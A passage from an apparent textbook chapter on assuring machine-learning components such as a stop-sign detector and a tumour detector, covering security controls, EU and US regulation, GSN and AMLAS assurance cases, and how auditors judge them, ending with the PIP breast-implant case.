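The safety and security teams should share their results with each other. The security team might find that posters can imitate stop signs, which gives the safety engineers a new cause of needless braking to consider. The security team might also propose that the car refuse to run a model that somebody has changed. The safety engineers would then have to ask what happens if a damaged memory chip makes this check fail on a motorway. They might require the car to run the check only before it sets off, and to tell the driver if the function is unavailable.

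The QMS provides many of the controls, because it already governs who may change data, models and suppliers.

| Attack | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Named people approve every change; each image and label has a recorded source | An authorised labeller enters wrong labels on purpose |
| Misleading input | Requirements and tests for altered and false signs | The attacker uses a pattern that nobody tested |
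| Tampered model | The car runs only models that the maker has signed | Somebody altered the model before the maker signed it |
| Stolen model | Few people can download the model; a log records each download | A similar public model teaches the attacker enough |
| Compromised supplier | Supplier evaluation, fixed versions and acceptance tests | The hidden weakness doesn't appear in the tests |

A hash shows that a model file has changed, but an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the hash on the list. To guard against this, the maker signs each release with a secret key that it keeps away from both the car and the development computers. The car can check the signature without the secret key, so an attacker who breaks into the car can't sign a different model. The attacker may still try to bypass the check. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components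 and found that seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. The maker should therefore secure these access points before spending money on stronger cryptography.

Controls also need testing, and there is some evidence that developers have neglected this. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers which qualities of their software they had verified and validated. Of the 36 who answered, 83% had checked performance and 56% safety, but only 11% (four people) had checked security. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The answers also date from 2019, when only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning. The survey is therefore weak evidence about makers today, but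 it suggests that a team shouldn't assume its suppliers have tested for attacks.

### Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

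The relevant European standard, CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. The committee submitted it for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. Against poisoned data, for example, a maker might restrict access to the images, search for suspicious ones, block an affected dataset, retrain from a clean version and limit what the detector can do on its own. The draft also requires tests with a stated assumption about what the attacker knows, because a former employee may know enough to defeat a detector that resists strangers.

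The draft accepts that no provider can eliminate every risk. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative if it justifies the choice. The draft doesn't cover conventional IT security, so a maker that followed only the draft could have excellent checks for poisoned images but run them on a server with an easily guessed password.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. Most of these requirements will apply from 11 December 2027. If a high-risk AI system is covered by that Act and meets its requirements, the law also deems it to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. In 2026 the European Union added this rule to the AI Act itself, as Article 42(3), to make it more visible.

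The rule applies only if the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so general measures such as access control may not be enough. It does not cover accuracy and robustness, which remain separate requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices and vehicles that need type approval, so the rule does not apply to the tumour detector or the stop-sign detector. It could help the maker of an internet-connected lift with a camera that stops the doors from closing on people.

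For cars, UN Regulation 155 makes type approval conditional on a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for the vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but carmakers commonly use it to meet these requirements.

EU law requires makers of medical devices to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Article 15 will also apply to high-risk components such as the tumour detector. In the US, makers of connected devices must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers threats such as data poisoning and model theft. The closest equivalents to ISO/SAE 21434 are ANSI/AAMI SW96, for security risk management, and IEC 81001-5-1, for security activities over the life cycle of health software.

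### Patching fast or revalidating fully

When attackers are already exploiting a weakness, they can continue while the maker tests a patch. But a hasty patch can make the car miss signs, and repeating the full stop-sign test would take about a month with 20 cars each driving 500 miles a day. Some developers surveyed by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also said that it was difficult to fit patches into a formal design process.

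Makers can resolve much of this conflict by sorting patches according to what they change. Suppose a patch fixes a security flaw in the car's internet connection. The team can use hashes to confirm that the model, its processing and its settings haven't changed, and then replay recorded drives on the patched computer. If the detector always gives the same output for the same input, its detections should match the old ones frame by frame, and a single difference is a reason to stop. The team also has to check that the patch hasn't slowed the computer down, and all these checks together might take one night.

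Retraining the detector to resist a new sticker is a much larger change, because it may alter any of the detector's outputs. Testing on recorded drives can quickly reveal signs that only the old version found, but the maker needs separate evidence for the new version before claiming a rate of one miss in 20,000. In the meantime, the maker can reduce the danger without changing the model. If the attack uses false signs, the car could brake only where a map confirms the stop sign. If it hides real ones, the maker could switch the function off and tell drivers clearly. Both measures carry risks, since the map may be out of date and drivers may have come to rely on the function. The team should therefore design and test them before the product goes on sale, while there is no time pressure.

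Legal deadlines leave makers some time to test a fix. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These duties, which have applied since 11 September 2026, do not set a date for the fix itself. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to issue patches on a reasonable regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

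The AI Act could discourage security fixes. A tumour detector already on sale when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, and the amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model to close a security gap counts as such a change. A maker that expects it to count may be tempted to put off a good fix, so it should ask its notified body before it needs to make one.

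If the maker can't wait for full test results, it can release the patch and keep testing, but it needs a plan in case the later tests go badly. For most updates, the natural plan is to restore the previous version, but after a security patch that would bring back the weakness. Switching the function off is usually safer, if the maker has already checked that drivers notice when it's off.

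## Writing the assurance case and connecting it to quality records

By now the sign detector's team has a hazard analysis, requirements, datasets, a threat analysis, test reports and many quality records. An assurance case states what the maker claims about the detector and links each claim to its evidence. Without it, an assessor would have to guess which materials support each claim.

Some teams write the case in prose, but a long argument is easier to check as a diagram. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, points to several notations, including Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The differences between them matter less than the content of the case. Paterson and colleagues use GSN for the sign detector.

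### Goal Structuring Notation

A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The detector meets its limit on missed stop signs |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim splits into smaller ones | Argue separately about missed, false and misplaced signs |
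| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Verification report, version 3 |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Where the claim applies | British roads, up to 40 mph |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the argument takes as true | The hazard analysis found the right requirements |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why a step is reasonable | Why the team chose these test conditions |

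One kind of arrow means "supported by" and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. Another connects a claim to its context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

Context is easy to overlook because it isn't evidence. If the car maker raises the function's maximum speed from 40 to 60 mph, every test report stays the same, but the team has to re-examine every claim it made for 40 mph.

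Arguments for similar products have similar structures, so engineers often reuse them. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They propose writing down patterns that keep the structure of a good argument and leave blanks for the details of each product. Teams still have to choose the right pattern. For example, if a pattern relies on a second sensor that their car doesn't have, the argument will be wrong even if they fill in every blank correctly.

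### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside the model. Paterson and colleagues divide it into six stages with 18 activities. The last activity in each stage is to fill in a GSN pattern with that stage's results.

| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
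| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which requirements apply to the component | Requirements allocated to the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Translate them into requirements on the model and validate the translation | Model requirements; validation results | The translation is valid, and the model meets the result |
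| 3. Data | Model requirements | Set data requirements; generate and validate three datasets | Justification report; data log; validation results | The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | Train, test and select models | Development log; internal test results | The development approach is sound, and the chosen model passes |
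| 5. Verification | Chosen model; model requirements; verification data | Test the model and, where possible, verify it formally | Results; justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on data not used in development |
| 6. Deployment | Chosen model; system and environment descriptions | Record assumptions; check the hardware and software; test the integrated component | Assumptions log; validation report; integration test plan and results | The component meets its requirements in the product, and the maker will manage broken assumptions |

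The requirements from the first stage don't depend on machine learning. They would be the same if the car read radio beacons on the signs. The argument includes the assumption that the system's safety engineers found the right requirements, so even a perfect AMLAS case doesn't cover a hazard they missed.

In the second stage, experts can review the model requirements, or the team can simulate a car whose detector meets them. A detector can meet the 95% requirement even if all its misses are on a few signs, and simulation is a good way to expose this weakness before the team trains a model.

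A weakness of AMLAS's fourth stage is that the development log, which the developers write themselves, is the evidence for three separate claims: that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate. In York's example, developers start from an autonomous truck's network because the truck and the car meet similar scenes, and they record this reason in the log. But a truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's. Somebody other than the developers should check such reasons.

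In the verification stage, the team needs good scores and also has to argue that the test computer is sufficiently like the one in the car and that the test data are adequate for the requirement. In the deployment stage, the team plans two kinds of monitoring. One compares the component's performance with its requirements during use, so that the product can switch to another component or mode if necessary. The other checks for changes in the environment or organisation that cast doubt on the requirements.

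Paterson and colleagues report on several applications of AMLAS. Festor and co-authors applied it to AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment and how the model could contribute to it. Borg and co-authors used AMLAS for a system that brakes for pedestrians, and emphasised the need to repeat stages as they learned more. Hawkins and co-authors applied all of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system with two main hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

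Paterson and colleagues mainly conclude that safety is a property of the whole system. AMLAS requires teams to trace each model requirement back to a hazard, but they need another method for the rest of the product, such as ISO 21448 for cars. Paterson and colleagues add that developers too often ask whether the technology is safe rather than whether the system around it is safe.

The applications are good evidence that teams can carry out the method but weaker evidence that it makes products safer. The method also takes a lot of work. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that the evidence it requires is complex and expensive to produce and that few tools exist to automate the process.

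### The stop-sign detector's argument in words

For the sign detector, the finished argument might read as follows. The evidence is hypothetical.

1. The detector meets its safety requirements for stop signs on British roads, by day and night, at up to 40 mph and with visibility of at least 350 metres. The argument assumes that the car maker's hazard analysis produced the right requirements. It covers development in steps 2 to 5 and deployment in step 6.
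2. The limits on the model are strict enough to meet the requirements on the detector.
   - Evidence: simulated approaches with a detector that only just meets the limits, and a review by engineers who didn't write them.
3. The data are good enough to train and test the model.
   - The data requirements are sufficient. Evidence: a report that justifies each one.
   - The images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Evidence: a comparison of the old and new cameras, relabelled samples, counts of physical signs in each class, and counts for each combination of conditions.
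4. The developers built and chose the model soundly.
   - Evidence: internal test results and a log of every training run, including the bad ones.
5. The model meets its limits on missed signs, false detections and position error.
   - Evidence: separate verification results for each limit and condition, on data that the developers never saw.
6. The detector still meets its requirements in the car.
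   - The car's computer doesn't make the model worse. Evidence: the same verification tests, run on that computer.
   - The car misses no more than one sign in 20,000. Evidence: 59,914 representative approaches without a miss.
   - The car responds safely outside its operating domain. Evidence: tests in which it meets thick fog.

A complete assurance case would need another branch for altered signs, supported by the threat analysis.

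Writing the argument out makes a bad step harder to hide. In Hawkins's example, the second step would be the claim that a mean average precision of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements. No evidence could support this claim, because a detector can reach 0.90 while missing one sign in ten. A team that only collected test reports might never notice the problem, which a diagram of the argument would show as an empty circle where the evidence should be.

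### Where the quality records enter

The report of 59,914 approaches without a miss is evidence about the product. But it supports the limit of one miss in 20,000 only if people can trust the report, and this is where quality records enter:

- The version list shows that the test cars ran the detector that the maker is about to release.
- Training records and a repeat review of some drives show that the reviewers could recognise a missed sign.
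- An audit of the raw logs shows that the team counted every approach.

Problems in these records can change the result. If the reviewers notice only 80% of misses, a report of no misses supports a limit of only one in 16,000, and the team needs about 74,900 approaches to support one in 20,000. If someone wrongly discarded one miss as a camera fault, confidence in the one-in-20,000 limit falls from 95% to about 80%.

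To decide where a record belongs, the team can imagine that the record is perfect and ask whether the detector could still miss too many signs. The detector could do so even if every reviewer had flawless training records, so those records support trust in the test report rather than the claim about the detector.

GSN has a symbol for this, the assurance claim point. It marks a place in the main argument where a separate argument gives reasons for confidence. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 contains examples of claim points that support an assumption, a reasoning step and a piece of evidence. For the detector, an audit of the car maker's hazard analysis could support the assumption in step 1. A statistician's review could support the reasoning from 59,914 approaches to one miss in 20,000, and the version list could support the test report.

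AMLAS doesn't completely separate the two kinds of claim. For example, its main argument includes the process claim that verification was independent of development. This does little harm if everyone remembers that an independent team can also run a poor test. But it would be a mistake to use the supplier's ISO 9001 certificate as direct evidence that the detector is safe, because the auditor didn't assess the detector.

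The table matches common records to claims and standards. ISO/PAS 8800 and EN 18286 have different purposes, so the matches are approximate. The EN 18286 numbers come from CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft. A car supplier mainly needs the ISO/PAS 8800 column, while the maker of a tumour detector needs the EN 18286 column.

| QMS record | Claim that it supports | ISO/PAS 8800 clause and work product | EN 18286 draft clause |
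|---|---|---|---|
| Approved requirements, with links to hazards | The requirements address the hazards | 9: safety requirements and input space definition | 8.1, 8.3 |
| Image sources, exclusions and approvals | The data represent the operating domain | 11: dataset requirements and life cycle evidence | 8.5 |
| Labeller training and relabelled samples | The labels are accurate enough | 11: life cycle evidence | 7.2, 8.5 |
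| Log of all training runs | The chosen model wasn't a lucky result | 10: development process | 8.3 |
| Validation of labelling and training software | The tools didn't introduce errors | 15: work products on confidence in tools | 7.1 |
| Supplier evaluation and acceptance tests | The pretrained model is suitable | 10: development process | 9.2 |
| Verification report | The model meets its requirements | 12: verification report | 8.4 |
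| List of who built and could access the verification data | The developers didn't influence the test | 12: verification report | 5.3, 8.4 |
| Version list with hashes | The tested detector is the released one | 12: integrated AI system | 4.5, 9.3 |
| Nonconformities and corrective actions | No known defect invalidates the evidence | 8: assurance argument | 9.6 |
| Internal audit reports | People followed the procedures behind the other records | 7: safety management work products | 10.2 |
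| Field monitoring reports | The assumptions still hold in use | 14: work products on operation | 9.4 |

Only the verification report and the field reports contain direct evidence of how well the detector performs. The other records mostly help people judge whether they can rely on that evidence.

Under EN 18286, a maker can share QMS documents between products but needs evidence for each AI system, as Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a BSI presentation. For example, three detectors can share one labelling procedure, but each needs its own relabelled samples.

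The team can also follow the links from records to claims when something goes wrong. The supplier that discovered its labellers were skipping half-hidden signs would trace the faulty label records to the claims they support, which concern data accuracy and internal test results. It would then reopen both claims and the choice of model that depended on them.

### Prescribed processes or argued evidence

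People disagree about how much of this work a standard should prescribe. A standard can set out the steps and let assessors check that the maker followed them. It can instead leave the steps to the maker and require an argument, based on evidence about the product, that it is safe.

Prescribed steps are easier to check and compare. Two assessors with the same list should reach similar conclusions, and a good writer can't explain away a skipped step. The steps also pass on lessons from past accidents so that teams don't have to relearn them. Aircraft software has a very good safety record under DO-178C and its predecessors, which set objectives for development and don't require a safety case. Redundant systems and trained crews deserve some of the credit, so the record doesn't settle the dispute. But test results alone can't demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, so an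 assessor has to rely heavily on how carefully engineers designed and built the system.

A safety argument backed by evidence is useful because nobody yet knows which steps reliably produce a safe model. A rule requiring 500 images of each sign could be excessive for one detector and far too weak for another. ISO therefore built ISO/PAS 8800 around an assurance argument for each project instead of detailed requirements. Chen and colleagues note that makers of cars in which AI handles the whole driving task can't easily rely on compliance alone, because validated standards for such new technology are lacking. They also criticise prescriptive approaches for producing extensive documents that are hard to adapt.

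It makes sense to prescribe a step if engineers know what goes wrong without it, and to ask for an argument if they don't. For example, every team should record the version it tested and keep developers away from the verification data, but no general rule can set how many foggy images a team needs. ISO/PAS 8800 already combines the two approaches. As Hawkins explains, it requires pass and fail criteria for every test case and links between dataset requirements and safety requirements, but each team has to justify its own measures.

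### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

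Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. A team that needs 59,914 approaches without a miss has a strong motive to decide that a missed sign was too dirty to count. Leveson also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

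A tidy diagram doesn't prevent these problems. Chen and colleagues note that GSN shows how an argument fits together but gives limited help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house, and renaming them "risk cases". A team can also record its doubts as part of the argument. This is a central idea of Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who call such doubts defeaters. A defeater for the stop-sign limit might be that only about 60 of the test approaches took place in heavy rain. The team must record this doubt and respond by running more tests, excluding heavy rain from the operating domain, or openly accepting the remaining risk.

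Assurance 2.0 also limits the argument to five kinds of step. Side claims give the reasons a step is valid, and quality records often support these claims.

| Kind of step | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim specific | "Handles stop signs safely" becomes "misses at most one in 20,000" | The limit is low enough to be safe |
| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent one | A claim about the released detector becomes one about the tested detector | Both are the same version |
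| Decomposition: split a claim | Missed, false and misplaced signs | No other kind of error matters |
| Calculation: derive a number | 59,914 approaches without a miss support the limit with 95% confidence | The approaches are independent and representative |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to a document | The test report shows that the car missed no signs | The reviewers counted misses correctly |

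The aim is to justify confidence so well that no credible new information would overturn it. This is a very high standard for a sign detector, because road workers could put up a new kind of temporary stop sign tomorrow. It is more realistic as a goal to work toward than as a condition for release.

Recording doubts doesn't remove confirmation bias either, because the same people may decide which doubts to record. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the framework's unsolved problems. They propose a template that examines each phase of the work under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. For verification, the team could ask about its test images under "materials" and its reviewers' training under "people". The template should help a team find topics it forgot,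 but it won't stop people from favoring answers that suit them.

An outside reviewer who looks for faults may be a better safeguard, provided they check the evidence properly. The Nimrod project's independent adviser supported the safety case without properly checking the contractor's reports. The reviewer needs enough time, access to the raw evidence and the authority to delay the release.

Experiments are needed to show whether safety cases improve judgement. The applications of AMLAS described above don't show this, because they don't compare assessors with and without a safety case. Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS further through case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insights.

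A fair experiment could give two groups of assessors the same seriously flawed evidence, such as a test set without night images, and give only one group the safety case. If 50% of assessors without the safety case and 70% of those with it would find the flaw, the experiment would need about 93 assessors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Leveson is right, the group with the safety case might instead find the flaw less often, because a persuasive argument may make it harder to notice.

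### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train on labelled data before release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying out actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for such models.

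The first stage stays the same. In the second, the requirements on the model overlap more with those on the whole system, because the model often controls what the system does. The third stage changes most, because the team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting three datasets. The four data criteria apply mainly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real world accurately and cover the operating environment. In the fourth stage, developers record the reward function, the formula that determines what the model learns to do. Verifiers look for ways the model earns rewards through unwanted behaviour. In the last stage, the team logs whole sequences of actions, since a single action may look harmless.

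Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and spent an average of about 16 steps in unsafe zones, so the developers passed it on for verification. It also passed 500 general verification trials. But in 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, it reached the goal only 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage.

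The example shows why targeted tests are useful, but the evidence for passing was weak from the start. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would do at least as well in the internal trials about one time in 12. An average also can't show that each mission stays within 20 steps. If the vehicle spent 80 steps in unsafe zones on every fifth mission and none on the others, its average would be 16.

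Two formulas in the paper contain errors that an independent reviewer should catch. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The formal safety properties also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the mistakes are in the write-up, not the software, but in a safety case the team would have to check the formulas against the code it ran.

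Generative AI creates different problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies to develop templates for systems such as language models and AI agents. Developers often discover what these models can do only after training, so they can't derive every claim from a specification written in advance. Many tasks also have no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may change the model in ways the product maker can't control.

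Lee and colleagues sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and offer four reusable patterns. The patterns cover risks that developers discover through evaluation, comparisons with an existing system when no correct answers exist, models that keep changing, and decisions based on risk thresholds. Lee and colleagues illustrate the approach with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

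The comparison pattern would suit the rented language model that rates the urgency of doctors' referral notes. The product's maker could claim that the model misses urgent cases no more often than the nurses who currently rate the notes. But if the nurses miss 10% of urgent cases, a model that misses 9% would pass, so the maker also has to argue that the nurses' miss rate is acceptable. The claim should name the exact model version. If the daily check finds changed ratings, the maker should treat the claim as unsupported until it has repeated the comparison.

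## How auditors and regulators judge the result

The people who assess a finished assurance case didn't write it, and they usually have days rather than months to decide whether to believe it. They may audit the maker's management system, review its technical documents, test the product or decide whether to approve it. One organisation often does several of these jobs, but each leads to a different kind of statement.

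| Assessment | Who does it | What they see | What they sample | What the result states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system audit | Auditors from a certification body or notified body | Procedures, records and people at work | A few projects and a few records from each | The system met the standard, for a stated scope, when the auditors visited |
| Review of technical documents | Specialists at a notified body or regulator | Requirements, risk analysis, test reports, user instructions | Sometimes one product from a group of similar ones | The documents show that this design meets the rules |
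| Product test | A laboratory or technical service | The product itself | A few units and a limited set of conditions | This version gave these results under these conditions |
| Approval decision | An authority, or a notified body issuing a certificate | Mostly reports by the maker and other assessors | Usually nothing new | The maker may sell this product for this use |

The careful supplier's detector, which fails at night, could pass all four checks. An auditor would find its records in good order. A reviewer would notice the problem only by asking for separate scores for each lighting condition, and a tester only by driving at night. The official who approves the car relies mostly on the others' reports.

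Sampling also limits what auditors find. If one of a company's 40 project files contains forged approvals, an auditor who opens four files at random has a 10% chance of opening that one. If the company chooses the four files, the chance is probably close to zero.

### A tumour detector in the EU

Suppose the tumour detector is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class in EU medical device law. Its maker hires a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess such products. Auditors visit the maker to examine its quality management system, and specialists review the technical documents.

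For class IIb, the notified body must review the documents of at least one representative device from each group of similar devices before it issues a certificate. It samples the others later. If a maker sells detectors for lung, liver and kidney tumours in one group, the certificate may cover the liver detector before the notified body has read that detector's test report.

The certificate lasts up to five years. Auditors return at least once a year and must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The maker, not the notified body, signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules, so makers should check the current text.

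### One assessment for two laws

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes AI Act checks part of this procedure. The original Act already required the notified body to check a high-risk component against the Act's technical requirements during the product assessment, but the relevant article didn't mention the QMS. The amendment, which the European Union calls a technical correction, gives auditors more to examine by adding an assessment of the QMS and regular audits afterwards.

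The notified body also gets access to the training, validation and test data. If it isn't satisfied with the maker's tests, it can ask for more or run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters if it has no other reasonable way to check conformity. These powers could make a real difference, because an assessor can, for example, count how many scans in the dataset came from each brand of scanner. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the maker has to retrain the model before applying again.

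Few organisations have experience of assessing products under the AI Act, so the amendment lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and some other products start without a separate designation. This applies only if an authority has already checked their independence and their competence in AI, so a body that has assessed only hip implants shouldn't qualify on its existing designation alone.

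According to the amendment's introduction, the arrangement lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself says only that these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the arrangement does end after 18 months, a body still waiting for its designation when the duties for components of products begin on 2 August 2028 couldn't assess them. A maker should ask its notified body now whether it has applied, and for which types of AI. Designations will use codes for both the product law and the AI technology, so a body may be able to assess some models but not others.

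A high-risk component doesn't by itself require a maker to use a notified body. Where product law allows it, as it does for toys, the amendment preserves the self-assessment route described earlier, which is based on harmonised standards. The maker of a toy robot whose camera stops the motor near a child's fingers might eventually use this route. The maker of the class IIb tumour detector can't, because medical device law doesn't allow it.

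### The same detector at the FDA

In the US, the maker would probably apply for 510(k) clearance, submitting its test results and a comparison with an older detector. FDA reviewers read the submission and can ask for more evidence, but they don't normally run the software themselves or visit the maker first. If they accept the comparison, they send a letter that clears the detector for the stated use. For the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval instead, the FDA normally inspects the maker's quality system before it decides.

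Inspections of other makers come later, and the FDA chooses sites partly by risk. Inspectors list the problems they find but don't issue a certificate. Since the new quality rule took effect in February 2026, they can also read internal audit reports, which the old rule generally exempted. This access is useful to inspectors, but it could tempt companies to write less candid reports.

The order of these checks matters for the talented supplier described earlier, which can't say which images trained its model. If that supplier made a tumour detector with excellent test results, it might get 510(k) clearance in the US and then fail an inspection a year later. In the EU, a competent QMS audit would stop the detector before its first sale.

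### Cars, aircraft parts and self-declaration

In the EU, the stop-sign detector is approved only as part of the car. A technical service tests the car, and a national authority approves the type of car and checks that the maker can keep building it to the approved design. In the US, where makers certify their own cars, the road safety regulator buys some of them, tests them against federal standards and can order a recall. No federal standard covers the detection of stop signs, so these tests wouldn't reveal a detector that misses signs at night unless the fault also affected something they measure.

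Aviation authorities get involved much earlier. They agree with the applicant on how to show compliance before most of the work begins, as the FAA did with Collins Aerospace. For airborne software, the FAA typically reviews the plans, the development, the verification and the final result. A reviewer who sees the test plan can object to missing night images before anyone has paid for the tests. Authorities also delegate many checks to authorised engineers, some of whom work for the applicant, so the process is less independent than it sounds. Before an airline can install an approved part, someone also has to show that it works safely in that type of aircraft.

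With self-declaration, nobody outside the company examines the product before sale. The maker signs a declaration and keeps the technical documents, which an authority may ask for later. Self-declaration is reasonable for many low-risk products, but it gives a buyer only the maker's promise, backed by legal liability.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certified QMS while it filled breast implants with unapproved silicone. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, gives the dates. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants to its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design documents and certified the design in March 2004. The documents specified a gel from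 the supplier Nusil, but PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002.

TÜV audited PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million faulty implants to an estimated 400,000 women. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had their implants removed, and 7,500 had a problem such as a leak, infection or inflammation.

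TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and the design of its breast implants, but patients needed to know what was inside the implants. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that it never tested the implants and that PIP gave its auditors complete documents about the approved gel.

PIP's purchasing records did contain evidence of the fraud. The Cour de cassation notes that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it hadn't invented any purchases of the approved gel. Anyone who compared the gel bought with the implants made could have seen that they didn't match.

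Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed PIP. Germany's federal court asked for an interpretation of EU law. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

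This rule seems circular, because the best evidence was in records that auditors had no general duty to read. German and French courts reached opposite results. Schmitt lost her final appeal in June 2017, and German courts had dismissed the last of the claims there by November 2023, after more than 240 decisions by TÜV's count. They found that TÜV had done its duty, but they didn't rule out that a notified body could be liable to patients. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) expressly left that possibility open.

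The French courts avoided the circularity by looking at what the auditors had done. The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department and told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit. On this view, they already had the suspicious evidence, and it should have led them to make an unannounced visit. That visit would have uncovered the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

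TÜV's objections were plausible. It argued that auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many materials, allow for stock and cancelled orders, and work out how much each type of implant needed. It also argued that complaints gave little warning because the rupture rate of PIP's implants had been about average until late 2009. Still, cancelled orders can't easily explain a year without any purchases of the main ingredient, and a call to Nusil would have settled the matter.

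In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and a provisional payment of €3,000 to each of 13,456 women, about €40 million in total (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Two years later, the same court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

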